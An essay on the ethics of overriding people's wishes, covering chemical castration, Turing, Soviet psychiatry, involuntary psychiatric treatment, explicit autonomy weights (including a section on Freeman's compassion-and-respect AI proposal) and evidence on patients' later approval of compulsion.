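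The ethical case for giving the drugs to men who want them is fairly simple, because replacing some of a person's goals does not wrong him if he has asked for it. In il Giornale's *Dal 2028 farmaci anti-libido ai detenuti per reati sessuali in Gran Bretagna*, Winder recalls a man who was amazed, a few weeks into treatment, that he could follow the plot of a film. Before that, sexual images had gone round in his head all the time, and he no longer wanted them. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he had a desire that he disowned, and treatment removed it. The drug may not have restored any earlier self, since he could have had these thoughts since adolescence. Other patients described "a redefined sense of self" as one of the benefits.

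His consent has to be real, though. Winder and colleagues report that some participants wrongly believed they had to take the drugs as a condition of their release. Like Alex, who agreed to stay in hospital with a guard outside the door, they may have been giving in to a threat that nobody meant to make. Some also feared that their normal sexual desire would never return, and emerging evidence suggests that SSRIs can have lasting sexual effects. Some men had used arousal to cope with past trauma, and losing it sometimes seemed to leave them more distressed and more likely to harm themselves.

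Making chemical castration compulsory for sex offenders would change the purpose of the treatment. Practical Ethics' *On plans to extend use of chemical castration for sex offenders* calls the drugs a dual-purpose intervention because doctors can give them to benefit the patient, to protect the public, or both. British prescribing guidelines put the patient's wellbeing first and treat lower risk to others as an added benefit. If public protection becomes the main purpose, consent may matter less, since governments already imprison offenders and quarantine infectious people without their consent. The article also argues that giving the drugs without consent could be compatible with British human rights law.

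Another question is whether a man benefits from losing a desire that he was content to act on. The drug might keep him out of prison, which is a benefit by his own standards. Beyond that, anyone who says the drug is good for him is judging his ends by an outside standard. It would be more honest to say that the drug is good for the children he might otherwise abuse. Protecting them can be a powerful reason to treat him, but it falls under the police power, which requires evidence that he is likely to offend, that the drug would make this less likely, and that supervision or a longer sentence would not do as well.

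Winder opposes compulsion on practical grounds. About 15,000 men in England and Wales are serving sentences for sexual offences, and her team estimates that a quarter of them might benefit from the drugs. If courts medicated everyone convicted of these offences, they would treat about three men with no apparent need for every one who might be helped. According to Digi24, she also fears that offenders would lose trust in the service. A man who now asks for help with thoughts about children might keep quiet if asking could lead to compulsory treatment.

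Proctor (2025), in *The problem with chemically castrating sex offenders*, objects that courts make too many mistakes to be trusted with such drugs. He is a former member of Parliament whom police once investigated over false allegations of child abuse. His objection also applies to prison, since a wrongly convicted man cannot get his years back. It is a stronger objection to the drugs than to prison to the extent that they do permanent damage. Much of their effect wears off when treatment stops, but bone loss and sexual problems might persist.

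### Alan Turing and the Soviet dissidents

Britain has forced this kind of treatment on someone before, and almost everyone now regards the case as a disgrace. In 1952 a court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for a sexual relationship with another man. To avoid a likely prison sentence, he accepted probation on condition that he undergo hormone treatment. For a year, doctors gave him synthetic oestrogen, which made him impotent and caused his breasts to grow. He died of cyanide poisoning in 1954, more than a year after the treatment ended, and an inquest ruled his death a suicide. The government pardoned him in 2013.

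Turing agreed to take the hormones, but his agreement meant little if judged against Wertheimer's baseline, which is how a person is entitled to be treated. The state should have left him alone, so making him choose between hormones and prison was a threat. A man serving a fair sentence for rape is not entitled to be free, so an offer of earlier release in return for treatment might be a genuine inducement.

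Turing's treatment might well have counted as a success on questionnaires like those in the British programme, since it suppressed his sexual drive. The mistake was to treat his desire as a problem. It harmed nobody, he had not disowned it, and it was not a recent change in his character. American psychiatrists listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a doctor of the time could have told him in good faith that he was ill.

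Soviet psychiatrists went further and treated political opinions as evidence of illness. Andrei Snezhnevsky and his school in Moscow described "sluggish schizophrenia", which supposedly developed so slowly that a patient could seem almost normal for years. Its signs could include "reformist delusions", such as a fixed belief that society needed to change. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the authorities used this and similar diagnoses to confine dissidents in psychiatric hospitals without an ordinary trial.

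One of them was Leonid Plyushch, a Ukrainian mathematician and human rights campaigner. He entered a special psychiatric hospital in 1973, where doctors gave him large doses of haloperidol, a standard antipsychotic, as well as insulin. After his release in 1976, he told a press conference in Paris that he had lost interest first in politics, then in science, and finally in his wife and children. His doctors could have recorded his loss of interest in politics as an improvement, but the rest of his account shows that the drugs had dulled his interest in everything he cared about rather than correcting any particular belief.

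Plyushch's case shows a weakness in judging a goal by the person's history. He had held his opinions for years, which would normally suggest that they were his own. But if an illness can develop for decades without visible signs, a psychiatrist can call even a long-held conviction a symptom. Foreign psychiatrists protested for years, and in 1983 the Soviet psychiatric society resigned from the World Psychiatric Association when it was likely to be expelled.

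A safeguard against this kind of abuse is to require evidence of illness that does not depend on the unwelcome goal. If Plyushch's doctors had left his politics out of the file, they would have had little basis for a diagnosis. The same check is easy to run on the manic man. His partner dislikes the stranger and stands to lose money, so a second psychiatrist could assess him from notes that leave out the gift. She would still find a man who has hardly slept for more than a week, and she could listen for racing speech and grand ideas on other subjects. If she found nothing else wrong with him, his doctors would have no good reason to think he was ill and should not inject him.

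## Setting the weights openly

Suppose the second psychiatrist also finds the man manic, and an assessor finds that he cannot make the decision about medication. His doctors still have to decide whether the likely benefit of the drug justifies forcing it on him. If they go ahead, they will probably write in their notes that they balanced his wishes against the risks, but they are unlikely to record how much weight they gave his wishes, or how much smaller the risk would have had to be for them to accept his refusal.

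### Thresholds nobody has stated

A hospital that treats some patients who refuse medication and leaves others alone is applying a threshold, even if nobody has stated it. If two patients differ only in how likely they are to come to serious harm, and the hospital medicates the one with a 30% risk but not the one with a 10% risk, its threshold for cases like theirs lies somewhere between 10% and 30%.

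The argument for stating the figure is that people cannot dispute it otherwise. If a hospital says it treats patients like this one when their risk is above 20%, the patient can reply that his risk is only 15%, or that 20% is too low a threshold for anyone. If it says only that his doctors used their judgement, he has nothing definite to answer, and he can't find out whether the hospital in the next town would have let him go.

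This inference works only if the hospital is fairly consistent. If it medicates the patient at 10% and releases the one at 30% because different doctors were on duty, its decisions don't imply any single threshold. That inconsistency would give patients even more reason to want a single threshold.

Countries differ in how often they override people. In 2019 Luke Sheridan Rains and colleagues compared involuntary psychiatric admissions in 22 countries, mostly in Europe. The median was about 106 per 100,000 people a year. Austria had the highest rate, at 282, and Italy the lowest, at 14.5. Hans Joachim Salize and Harald Dressing had found a similar spread within the European Union in 2004, from 6 in Portugal to 218 in Finland.

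Later figures vary even more within the United States alone. Gi Lee and David Cohen collected counts of emergency psychiatric detentions from 25 states and found annual rates ranging from 29 per 100,000 people in Connecticut to 966 in Florida.

Rates of involuntary admission don't show how much weight a country gives to patients' wishes, even though Austria's rate is about nineteen times Italy's. Some places count every short emergency hold, including repeated holds of the same person, while others count only longer admissions. Sheridan Rains and colleagues also found higher rates in countries with more psychiatric beds, higher incomes and higher health spending. A shortage of beds limits how many people doctors can admit, whatever weight they give to patients' wishes. A low rate may mean that good local services prevent crises, or that families and prisons deal with people whom another country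 would put in hospital. It may also mean that more patients agree to stay under pressure, as Alex did after noticing the guard outside the door.

Sheridan Rains and colleagues found no relationship between a country's rate of compulsory admission and any feature of its legislation that they examined. Austria has a higher rate than Italy, even though its law requires a serious danger to someone's life or health, while Italy's allows compulsory treatment when a person urgently needs it and refuses.

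So a published legal test does not show the threshold that doctors actually apply, which is a good reason to ask them for it. But the same finding suggests that writing a number into a statute may not change practice. A stated weight would probably make a difference only if doctors had to record their estimates in each case and someone compared those estimates with what the doctors did.

### Freeman's two multipliers

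A programmer who wants software to compare outcomes has to specify the weights that a doctor can leave vague. In Freeman's proposed AI system, each person has a compassion coefficient and a respect coefficient. When an action would help someone, the system multiplies the estimated benefit by that person's compassion coefficient. When an action would harm someone, it multiplies the estimated harm by that person's respect coefficient and counts the result against the action.

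Suppose the system could take 10 units of benefit from one person and give another person 12. If both coefficients are 1, the transfer scores 12 − 10 = +2, so the system makes it. If the respect coefficient is 10, the transfer scores 12 − 100 = −88, so the system doesn't make it. At that ratio, the second person would have to gain more than 100 units for the system to take 10 from the first.

Freeman rejected equal coefficients because they would make the system act like Robin Hood, taking things from anyone, including money and internal organs, whenever someone else needed them slightly more. People who were better off than their neighbours and understood the system would want to get rid of it. Freeman hoped to avoid that conflict by setting the ratio high enough that the vast majority of people would be no worse off under the system if it worked as designed.

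A very high ratio has the opposite problem, because almost everything anyone does harms somebody a little. Freeman's example was his own breathing, which uses oxygen others could have had and adds slightly to global warming. A system with a similar metabolism that cared only about avoiding harm would probably destroy itself.

He therefore wanted the highest ratio at which the system would still try to prevent most violent crime, which he guessed was about 10. He suggested that finding the right number would require showing the system videos of violent crimes and comparing its estimates of what the victims lost and what the attackers gained.

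This method can permit an assault if the attacker would enjoy it enough. Suppose an assault would harm the victim by 60 units and benefit the attacker by 5. At a ratio of 10, the attacker's loss from being stopped counts tenfold, so stopping him scores 60 − 50 = +10 and the system intervenes. But if he would enjoy the assault twice as much, stopping him scores 60 − 100 = −40, and the system lets him continue. Most people would say that his enjoyment should not count at all. A ratio between harm and benefit can't produce that answer unless someone first decides which losses a person is entitled to complain about. Likewise, how much the manic man would enjoy giving away his partner's half is irrelevant to the partner's claim.

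### Does the ratio protect people from being helped against their will?

Freeman's examples all involve taking from one person to benefit another. Whether the ratio also limits paternalism depends on how the system treats a gain and a loss to the same person.

Suppose medication would cost the manic man 10 units now and save him 12 later. If the system nets the two, he gains 2 units overall, so it counts him as someone it has helped, doesn't apply the respect coefficient, and medicates him. If it scores the loss and the gain separately, the result is −88 again, and it leaves him alone.

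Freeman (2007), in *UCaRtMaAI paper* ("Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence"), an earlier message about the same proposal, suggests netting, in which gains and losses within one person's life cancel out. In this message, the system gives each person a single utility number for each situation, for example from 0 to 1023. If it compares only these totals, it cannot detect that a person has lost something he cares about on the way to a higher score. Freeman does not say outright in either message that gains and losses cancel out. But if they do, the ratio stops the system from sacrificing one person to another, but not from overriding a person for his own good. Preventing that would require a separate autonomy weight.

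The two messages also don't discuss persuading people or changing what they want, which any system of this kind would need a rule for. If the system scores a treatment by the goals a person has afterwards, it could score very well by making that person easy to please. Using the person's goals from before the treatment avoids this, but then the man's present delight in his mania counts against curing it.

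### Wei Dai's objection and the Bayesian Investor's

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a more basic problem, which Freeman quoted and answered. Economists often describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score so that the person always prefers the option with the highest expected score. But doubling all of one person's scores doesn't change which options he prefers. We therefore can't tell from his choices whether losing his savings lowers his score by 10 or 20, and without knowing that, nobody can weigh his loss against his partner's.

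Freeman replied that his system puts everyone on the same limited scale, so it can't double one person's numbers at will. He added that people compare utilities all the time. If one person wants to stay alive tomorrow and another wants dinner, nearly everyone will agree that the first desire is greater. Freeman argued that if people can make such comparisons, a computer program can too. It would have to, because it would constantly be choosing which person to help.

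The shared scale makes the addition possible, but only by assuming that everyone's best outcome is equally good and everyone's worst outcome equally bad. That may be a fair way to treat people, as giving each person one vote is, but it is a decision rather than a measurement. The example of life and dinner shows only that people can compare a very large interest with a very small one, while disputes about overriding someone usually concern interests much closer in size. A program that reproduced human comparisons would also reproduce human prejudices.

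An autonomy weight avoids part of this problem because it compares gains and losses within one life. But the manic man scores his options very differently than he did last month, so someone still has to put both sets of scores on one scale.

In *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, on the Bayesian Investor blog, Peter (2007) wrote that Freeman's proposal came close to what people would need if computing power were unlimited. His main complaint was that the proposal adjusts parameters until familiar cases come out the way we expect. He preferred a general method that could cope with conditions nobody has imagined yet. For example, he saw no need to worry about whether the system would pay a grocer, because he thought that if property rights are good for people, a system that understood what people want would work that out for itself. If it concluded otherwise, he thought, it might have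 found something better.

Peter has a point about the ratio of 10. Freeman proposed to fit it to videos of violent crime, and there is no reason to think that a number chosen to stop muggings would also suit kidney donation or psychiatric drugs. But Peter's alternative requires us to be confident that the system understands what people want, and he also complained that he could find no clear explanation of how it would infer this from their behaviour. If the inference may be wrong, a heavy penalty for harming people is a sensible precaution, even if the system has found a better principle than property rights.

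### An illustrative rule

The following rule is invented, and no court or hospital uses it. It shows what an open autonomy weight might look like in a decision about treatment. For a patient who lacks capacity, doctors may override a refusal only if

*p* × *h* × *e* > *w* × *v* + *s*

where

- *p* is the probability of serious harm to the patient if nobody treats him
- *h* is how bad that harm would be
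- *e* is the share of the harm that treatment would prevent
- *v* is what he would lose by his own present goals
- *s* is the harm the treatment itself would do, such as side effects and the distress of being held down
- *w* is the autonomy weight.

The left side is the expected benefit of treating him. The right side is the harm, with the loss to his present goals multiplied by *w*.

The bank is already holding the manic man's transfer, so the remaining concern is what the rest of the episode might do to him. If losing his home and marriage counts as 100 units of harm and has a probability of 0.3, and treatment would prevent half of that expected harm, the expected benefit of treatment is 0.3 × 100 × 0.5 = 15. If treatment would also cause a loss of 2 units judged by his present goals, weighted by *w*, and 3 units of suffering, its total harm is 2*w* + 3. The benefit is greater than the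 harm only if *w* is below 6, so only then may the doctors treat him.

This table gives the benefit minus the harm for three probabilities and four weights. Doctors may treat him only where the result is above zero.

| Probability of harm | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 | *w* = 6 | *w* = 10 | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −4 | −10 | −18 | 1 |
| 0.3 | +10 | +6 | 0 | −8 | 6 |
| 0.5 | +20 | +16 | +10 | +2 | 11 |

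A psychiatrist who would force treatment on the man may give his wishes more weight than one who would not. Suppose the first uses a weight of 10 and thinks the probability of harm is 0.5, which gives +2, while the second uses a weight of 6 and thinks the probability is 0.3, which gives 0. They disagree about his prognosis, and they could settle that by looking at how his earlier episodes ended, without arguing about autonomy.

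The rule's result also depends heavily on how well the treatment works. In the trials described earlier, only about one acutely ill person in five improved because of the drug. If the share of harm prevented is 0.2 rather than 0.5, the expected benefit falls from 15 to 6, and the break-even weight falls from 6 to 1.5. A doctor who gives the man's wishes even twice the weight of his welfare would then have to leave him alone. The share should also exclude any harm that a milder measure would prevent. If freezing his accounts would prevent 40% of the harm, and adding the drug would raise that to 60%, only the additional 20% counts as the drug's benefit.

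The value of *v* is the easiest to get wrong. The man would say that missing this investment would cost him a fortune, and if the doctors accepted his figure, the grandest delusions would give the most protection against treatment. They can avoid this by judging his loss by his present goals and the real facts. If he wants to fund the business because he believes it will double his money, and it won't, stopping him does little to set back that goal. If he wants to fund it because helping a stranger matters more to him than anything else, stopping him sets back that goal a great deal, and a *v* of 2 is too low.

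### The rule under a ban, soft paternalism and hard paternalism

Someone who thinks it is always wrong to treat a person against his will for his own good can express this by setting *w* to infinity. No expected benefit can then justify treatment that would frustrate one of the person's present goals. The United Nations disability committee's position is close to this, because it applies even when the person cannot make the decision.

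A soft paternalist uses a finite weight for people who lack capacity or whose choice is otherwise not voluntary, and an infinite one for everyone else. The weight therefore jumps at the capacity threshold. Two men might understand their situation almost equally well, with one just below the threshold and the other just above it. If the finite weight *w* is 3, doctors may medicate the first man to prevent a 30% risk of ruin, but not the second, even to prevent certain ruin.

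Soft paternalists accept this jump, though it looks arbitrary, because they want there to be people whom no doctor can override. If the weight instead rose gradually as a person's abilities improved, every capable patient would have a finite weight, and a doctor who expected enough benefit could override any of them.

A hard paternalist gives a finite weight to what people lose by their own goals, though the weight can be much larger for capable people. Suppose it is 50 for them and we score C's death at 100 units. Then even if dialysis were certain to save her and did no harm itself, her doctors could force it on her only if she lost less than 2 units by her own goals. She would surely lose more than that if they sedated her every few days to keep her in a life she no longer wants.

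The same weight could still support a seat-belt law. If a driver has a 1% chance of a crash that would kill him, and a belt would halve that risk, the belt's expected benefit is 0.5 units. If the nuisance of wearing it is 0.005 units, multiplying that by 50 gives only 0.25. So a hard paternalist need not be eager to interfere with important decisions.

The rule leaves out the partner's half of the savings because nobody needs to show that keeping it would be good for the man.

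### False precision

One objection is that nobody knows these numbers. Clinicians predict suicide and violence poorly, and no instrument measures the value of a marriage in units. If a psychiatrist could say only that the man's risk was between 0.1 and 0.5, the break-even weight would be between 1 and 11. She could not use the rule to decide at a weight of 6, because 6 falls within that range.

Putting numbers on a guess can also make it look more reliable than it is. If the rule uses a weight of 6, a doctor who has already decided to treat the man needs only to raise his estimate of the probability from 0.3 to 0.35. The score then rises from 0 to +2.5, and his decision looks like the result of a calculation. A tribunal may find that harder to question than an open admission that he was worried.

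Using words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem, because one doctor may call a risk "serious" at 5% and another at 40%, and a patient reading the notes cannot tell which the doctor meant. A vague word also lets a doctor change the threshold from one patient to the next without noticing. It is better to give ranges, and to estimate the risk before applying the weight. The second psychiatrist could write down a range for the man's risk, and the doctors could then check whether the answer is the same across all of it. With a weight of 6, a risk between 0.35 and 0.5 always supports treatment, and a risk between 0.1 and 0.25 never does. If the range includes the threshold of 0.3, they know they need to find out whether the risk is above or below it, and may be able to wait until they have.

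The objection therefore succeeds against using the formula to make decisions, but it is much weaker against using it to find out what a decision depends on.

### Values that cannot be compared

A deeper version of the complaint is that there may be no correct number. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other, but they are not equally good either. Someone might be unable to rank a career as a lawyer against one as a clarinettist. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should settle the matter, but often it does not.

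The manic man's sister might also be unable to say whether forced injections are worse than a 30% risk to his marriage, and still be unable to say after learning that the risk is really 32%. If the two can't be ranked, no exact weight for his autonomy is correct.

Doctors who inject the man have not measured anything by choosing, just as a person who picks the clarinet has not discovered that music was worth more. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by defenders of explicit weights, that the doctors' choice must express a weight because they have to choose anyway. A stated weight still lets people check whether the doctors' decision is consistent with what they do for the next patient.

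Incommensurability also has limits, since extreme cases are easy to decide. Anyone would choose one tablet with no side effects over certain ruin, and a small overdraft over months of sedation. The sister might think a weight of 1 far too low and a weight of 30 far too high, and have no view on many of the numbers in between. In that case a hospital should publish a range and admit that its doctors can't calculate the right weight within it and have to use their judgment.

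### Rights that are not for trading

Some philosophers would reject the rule even if all its numbers were accurate. Freeman used "respect" as the name of a multiplier, but Lingle notes in *Rethinking Respect* that many philosophers think we owe respect to every person simply because she is a person. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen describes a morality of respect as a set of constraints on our behaviour, which come from recognising that rational agents have authority over their own lives even when they use it imprudently. On this view, a large enough benefit does not take away that authority.

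Freeman's proposal shows why this matters. Suppose each person's life is worth 100 units. At a ratio of 1, the system would kill one person to save two. At a ratio of 10, killing one person scores −1,000, so the system would not do it to save ten people. It would do it to save eleven, because saving eleven scores +1,100. A higher ratio only raises the number of people who must be saved before the system will kill. Anyone who believes the victim has a right not to be killed for their organs will want a rule that doesn't depend on how many people would be saved.

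The autonomy weight can't lead to that result, because it is used to compare gains and losses within one person's life. But a large enough benefit can still outweigh any refusal the weight applies to. A soft paternalist can answer that the weight applies only to people who cannot make the decision, and that capable people keep an absolute right to refuse. This answer will not satisfy the United Nations committee, which thinks both groups have that right.

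But someone can state an absolute right as openly as a weight. A patient can hold a hospital to the rule "Never medicate a capable adult for her own good" more easily than to a weight of 6. So this objection, if it is right, is a reason to make fewer trade-offs, but it doesn't support doctors who make them without disclosing the terms.

### Who sets the numbers

Britain already sets a related parameter openly. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in full health, and for many years it generally approved treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Because this threshold was public, the economist Karl Claxton and colleagues could argue in 2015 that it was too high. They estimated that the health service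 gained one QALY for about every £13,000 it spent elsewhere, so paying £30,000 for one did more harm than good.

In December 2025 the British government announced that it would raise the threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 as part of a deal on medicines with the United States. Publishing a number evidently doesn't ensure that the best argument about it wins, but publishing this one let everyone see that it had gone up.

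An autonomy weight would face the same kind of pressure. A government that wanted homeless people off the streets could lower it, and most voters would not expect the change to affect them. A hospital short of beds might raise it and justify this as respect for patients. People without such motives would still tend to choose what suits them, as the participants in Cologne did when they set limits on other people's choices. Any body that sets a default weight should therefore include people who have undergone compulsory treatment, including some who resent it.

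Where possible, the patient should set his own weight while he is well, which he can do without thinking about units. A woman with bipolar disorder could write down how high the risk of losing her home and marriage must be before she would want doctors to treat her against her will. If the other values are the same as the manic man's, an answer of 20% gives a weight of 3.5, and 50% gives 11. She could also give different answers for different measures, such as 5% for a hold on her bank account and 60% for an injection of a drug that once made her ill.

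This would work badly for someone in a first episode, who has no experience to base an answer on, and for people who have never been well as adults. They need others to choose a default for them. Even a woman who has had five episodes may guess wrongly about the sixth, so she should be able to change her figures whenever she is well.

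## Checking afterwards whether the override was right

Suppose the man's doctors decided to treat him and nurses injected him against his will. Three months later he is sleeping normally, still owns his house and thinks the stranger's business was a terrible idea. The obvious way to find out whether his doctors were right is to ask him.

### The "thank you" theory

In 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed that courts should commit people only if they had a severe, treatable illness that was stopping them from accepting treatment a reasonable person would accept. He expected these patients to be grateful later, so his proposal became known as the "thank you" theory. In its simplest form, the theory is that compulsory treatment is justified if the patient would approve of it after recovering.

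Philosophers disagree about how later approval could justify an act. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) argues that it can do so in the same way as prior consent. In his view, consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, which people can do afterwards. He distinguishes this from gratitude. If a prankster throws someone's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, the owner can be glad and still demand payment for the bag. Likewise, the man could be glad to have kept his house and still complain about the injection.

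Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, rejects consent given afterwards, using an example from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff. If someone steals your property and you later approve, it was still theft. A right to refuse treatment would also protect people very little if doctors could ignore a refusal and wait to see whether the patient eventually agreed.

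Patients who die before they can approve are a problem for Chwang's view. He replies that a doctor may act on a reasonable expectation of approval, just as a surgeon may operate if someone has tricked her into believing that the patient consented. But then the doctor's justification is the evidence she had at the time, whatever the patient says later. Alan Wertheimer, quoted in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, held a view close to this. He thought that later approval does not cancel the earlier refusal, but that if enough patients approve, doctors may have been right not to give such refusals too much weight. On either view, doctors need to know how many patients approve.

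### How many patients approve

In the largest study of this question, Stefan Priebe and colleagues interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries between 2003 and 2005, each within a week of admission. One month and three months after admission, they asked the patients to rate the decision to admit them from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). At one month 55% gave a rating above 5, and at three months 63% did. At three months, 24% gave a 10 and 13% gave a 0.

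The 63% comes from 1,497 of the 4,651 eligible patients. The rest left hospital before the first interview, were too ill for it, refused, or dropped out later. The true figure could be anywhere from about 20%, if all the missing patients disapproved, to about 88%, if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but someone who resents having been locked up may well avoid an interview about it. Some of those who answered were still in hospital, where they had a reason to seem cooperative.

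Approval also varied widely between countries. Priebe and colleagues checked each country for seven legal protections, such as guaranteed legal help or a court decision, and the last column shows how many they found.

| Country | Approved at three months | Eligible patients who answered | Legal protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 86% | 36% | 3 |
| Germany | 70% | 23% | 7 |
| Slovakia | 69% | 33% | 5 |
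| Czech Republic | 68% | 19% | 4 |
| Spain | 66% | 26% | 4 |
| Greece | 61% | 38% | 2 |
| Poland | 61% | 41% | 3 |
| Bulgaria | 58% | 56% | 4 |
| England | 54% | 39% | 1 |
| Lithuania | 51% | 38% | 3 |
| Sweden | 46% | 18% | 5 |

The results from Germany and England suggest that patients approve more where the law protects them better, but those from Italy and Sweden suggest the opposite. Differences in diagnosis and symptom severity did not explain the pattern. The study covered only one to five hospitals in each country, and the Swedish figure is based on 54 people, so the differences in the table may partly be between individual hospitals rather than countries.

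Approval may not last, either. In a related study at 22 English hospitals, 40% of 396 patients thought a year later that their admission had been justified. At three months, 50% of patients at 20 of those hospitals had approved. Different patients answered each time, so this is weak evidence of a decline, but the possibility raises a problem that Kasachkoff pointed out. If a patient approves of an admission in March and regrets it in December, the "thank you" theory gives no way to decide which answer counts.

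Gratitude seems to be rarer than approval. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* followed patients from two American hospitals, 64 of whom had said on admission that they did not need to be there. After discharge, 33 of them said they had needed it. Those who had felt coerced were less likely to change their minds (44%, against 72% of those who had not), and patients' ratings of how much coercion they had faced did not fall over time. In a South African study, *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that they had been admitted.

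A single rating also doesn't show what a patient objects to. Christina Katsakou and colleagues interviewed former patients, some of whom thought they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm. These patients also thought that help at home or a shorter voluntary stay might have been enough. The man's doctors should therefore ask him separately about the frozen account, the ward and the injection.

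### Cure or conditioning

Even if every patient approved afterwards, the treatment might have produced the approval. The man refused the drug while he wanted to fund the business. The drug was supposed to weaken that wish, and now that he no longer has it, his doctors are asking him whether they were right. He could give the same answer whether the drug restored his judgement or made him docile.

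A patient's approval is evidence that an override was justified only if patients are more likely to approve of justified overrides than unjustified ones. Suppose the man's psychiatrist thinks there is a 50% chance that she was right to treat him. If patients approve of 80% of justified overrides and 20% of unjustified ones, his approval raises that chance to 80%. If the drug makes 80% of patients approve whether or not the override was justified, the chance stays at 50%.

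Doctors can make the problem worse by explaining away patients' disapproval. If they count thanks as proof that treatment worked and complaints as a symptom, no answer could show that they were wrong. Research on "insight" can have the same fault. In the South African study, patients with good insight were more often pleased with their admission, but patients usually score higher on insight scales if they agree that they need treatment.

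Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the objection, that psychiatric drugs just make people agreeable. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* analysed 1,353 patients from ten European countries. At three months, 57.7% of those whom staff had medicated by force approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. But the forcibly medicated patients may have been angrier to begin with, and many of the others were presumably taking the same drugs willingly. If the drugs made people agreeable, patients in the American study would probably also have softened their ratings of coercion. Neither result rules out that a drug removes a particular goal and the patient then approves because he no longer misses it.

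Chwang answers that the cause of the approval matters. Brainwashing produces approval by bypassing a person's reasoning, but if a passer-by drags someone off an unsafe bridge, that person can still decide for himself whether the passer-by was right. Chwang admits that his line between good and bad causes is vague, and antipsychotics are hard to place. The nurses' injection bypassed the man's reasoning at the time, but it may have left him better able to reason now.

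His doctors can learn something from how his opinion responds to facts. Suppose they tell him the stranger's business is doing well. He might say he was still in no state to decide, or that they should have let him invest a little. Either answer would suggest that he is weighing what happened. If he agrees with whatever the last doctor told him, his approval is only weak evidence that they were right to override him.

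### Approval that the treatment did not produce

If the man had written while well that he wanted treatment in his next episode, his doctors could point to that document instead of to his thanks. The drug could not have produced approval that he gave before taking it, although an earlier course of treatment may have influenced that approval. His advance approval may also not count as consent. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, argues that people can always revoke consent to what others do to their bodies, and doubts that either earlier or later consent changes this. If Sun is right, an injection that he resists is still given without his consent, and his document is only good evidence that he would want it.

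Another check is to ask him again after he has stopped the drug. If he approves while taking it, changes his mind a few months after stopping, and approves again when he restarts, the drug is probably sustaining his approval. But the illness may also come back when he stops, so his doctors would have to find out whether he was sleeping and thinking normally when he changed his mind. They should not take away a drug he wants just to run this test, though many patients stop on their own. If he still approves after stopping, his approval may still have a bad cause, since a man can stay frightened of his doctors long after the drug has left his body.

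His doctors can also compare his approval with what he valued for years before the episode. If he approves because he still has the house he spent twenty years paying for, the treatment probably didn't create that reason. Like any test based on a person's history, this one doesn't work for people who have never been well as adults, and it could count against someone who has sensibly changed what he cares about.

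Each check can catch a mistake that the others miss. If the man asked for treatment in advance, still approves a year after his last dose, and gives a reason his partner would have recognised ten years ago, conditioning is a poor explanation of his approval. If none of these is true, his thanks should count for little as evidence that the override was right. Many patients will meet only some of these conditions, which is one reason to look at what happened to them as well as what they say.

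### Whether compulsion prevents harm

Patients nearly always look better a few months after an involuntary admission. *Suicidality and Hostility following Involuntary Hospital Treatment* found that 64.7% of the Bulgarian patients were at least moderately hostile on admission and 7.3% were three months later. But doctors admit people at their worst, and most crises pass. To measure the effect of compulsion, researchers need to compare these patients with similar patients who were not compelled.

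The 2013 trial described earlier, in which 36% of patients returned to hospital whether or not they were on a long order, was the Oxford Community Treatment Order Evaluation Trial (OCTET). A community treatment order lets doctors recall a discharged patient to hospital, for example if he stops his treatment. *Community treatment orders*, by the trial's researchers, reports that the orders typically lasted 183 days and the other group's supervised leave 8 days, while clinicians saw both groups equally often. Patients on orders spent 41.5 days in hospital and the others 48, a difference that chance could explain.

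Curtis (2014), in *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders*, objected that the trial had studied the wrong patients and that their psychiatrists probably did not enforce the orders firmly. He may be right about the patients. According to *Cost and quality-of-life impacts of community treatment orders*, participants had to be able to give informed consent, which would exclude many of the people whose forced treatment is easiest to justify. His complaint about weak enforcement is less convincing, because Rugkåsa, Yeeles and colleagues (2016), in *Recall of patients on community treatment orders over three years*, followed 198 of the patients and found that doctors had recalled 40% of them to hospital.

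Two earlier randomised trials also found no reduction in readmissions. In a 2017 review, Steve Kisely and colleagues combined all three trials, which covered 749 people, and found no clear benefit for readmission, social functioning or quality of life, though people under compulsion were less often victims of crime. Studies without random assignment have had more favourable results. *The epistemic challenges of CTOs* cites some in which orders may have shortened hospital stays for certain patients and reduced deaths from preventable physical illness, but the patients compared in those studies may have differed in other ways.

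### Strict and lenient doctors

No ethics committee would let researchers detain suicidal patients at random, but chance sometimes affects which patients hospitals detain. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examines people whom police or relatives had sent for emergency psychiatric evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The next available doctor usually took the most urgent case, so it was largely chance whether a patient got a doctor who was more or less inclined to detain people.

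One doctor committed 11% of the people evaluated, while 46 of the 424 doctors committed everyone. The average doctor evaluated only 39 first-time patients, so luck probably explains some of the extremes. Emanuel and colleagues measured the strictness of each patient's doctor from that doctor's other cases and compared patients who had arrived at the same hospital at similar times.

In an invented example of the method, a strict doctor commits 900 of 1,000 patients, and a lenient doctor commits 700 of 1,000 similar patients. Within three months, police charge 40 of the strict doctor's patients and 35 of the lenient doctor's with a violent crime. In each group, about 700 patients would have been committed by either doctor and 100 by neither, so they do not explain the difference. The five extra charges must come from the 200 patients whom only the strict doctor would commit, which means commitment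 added 2.5 charges per 100 people in that group.

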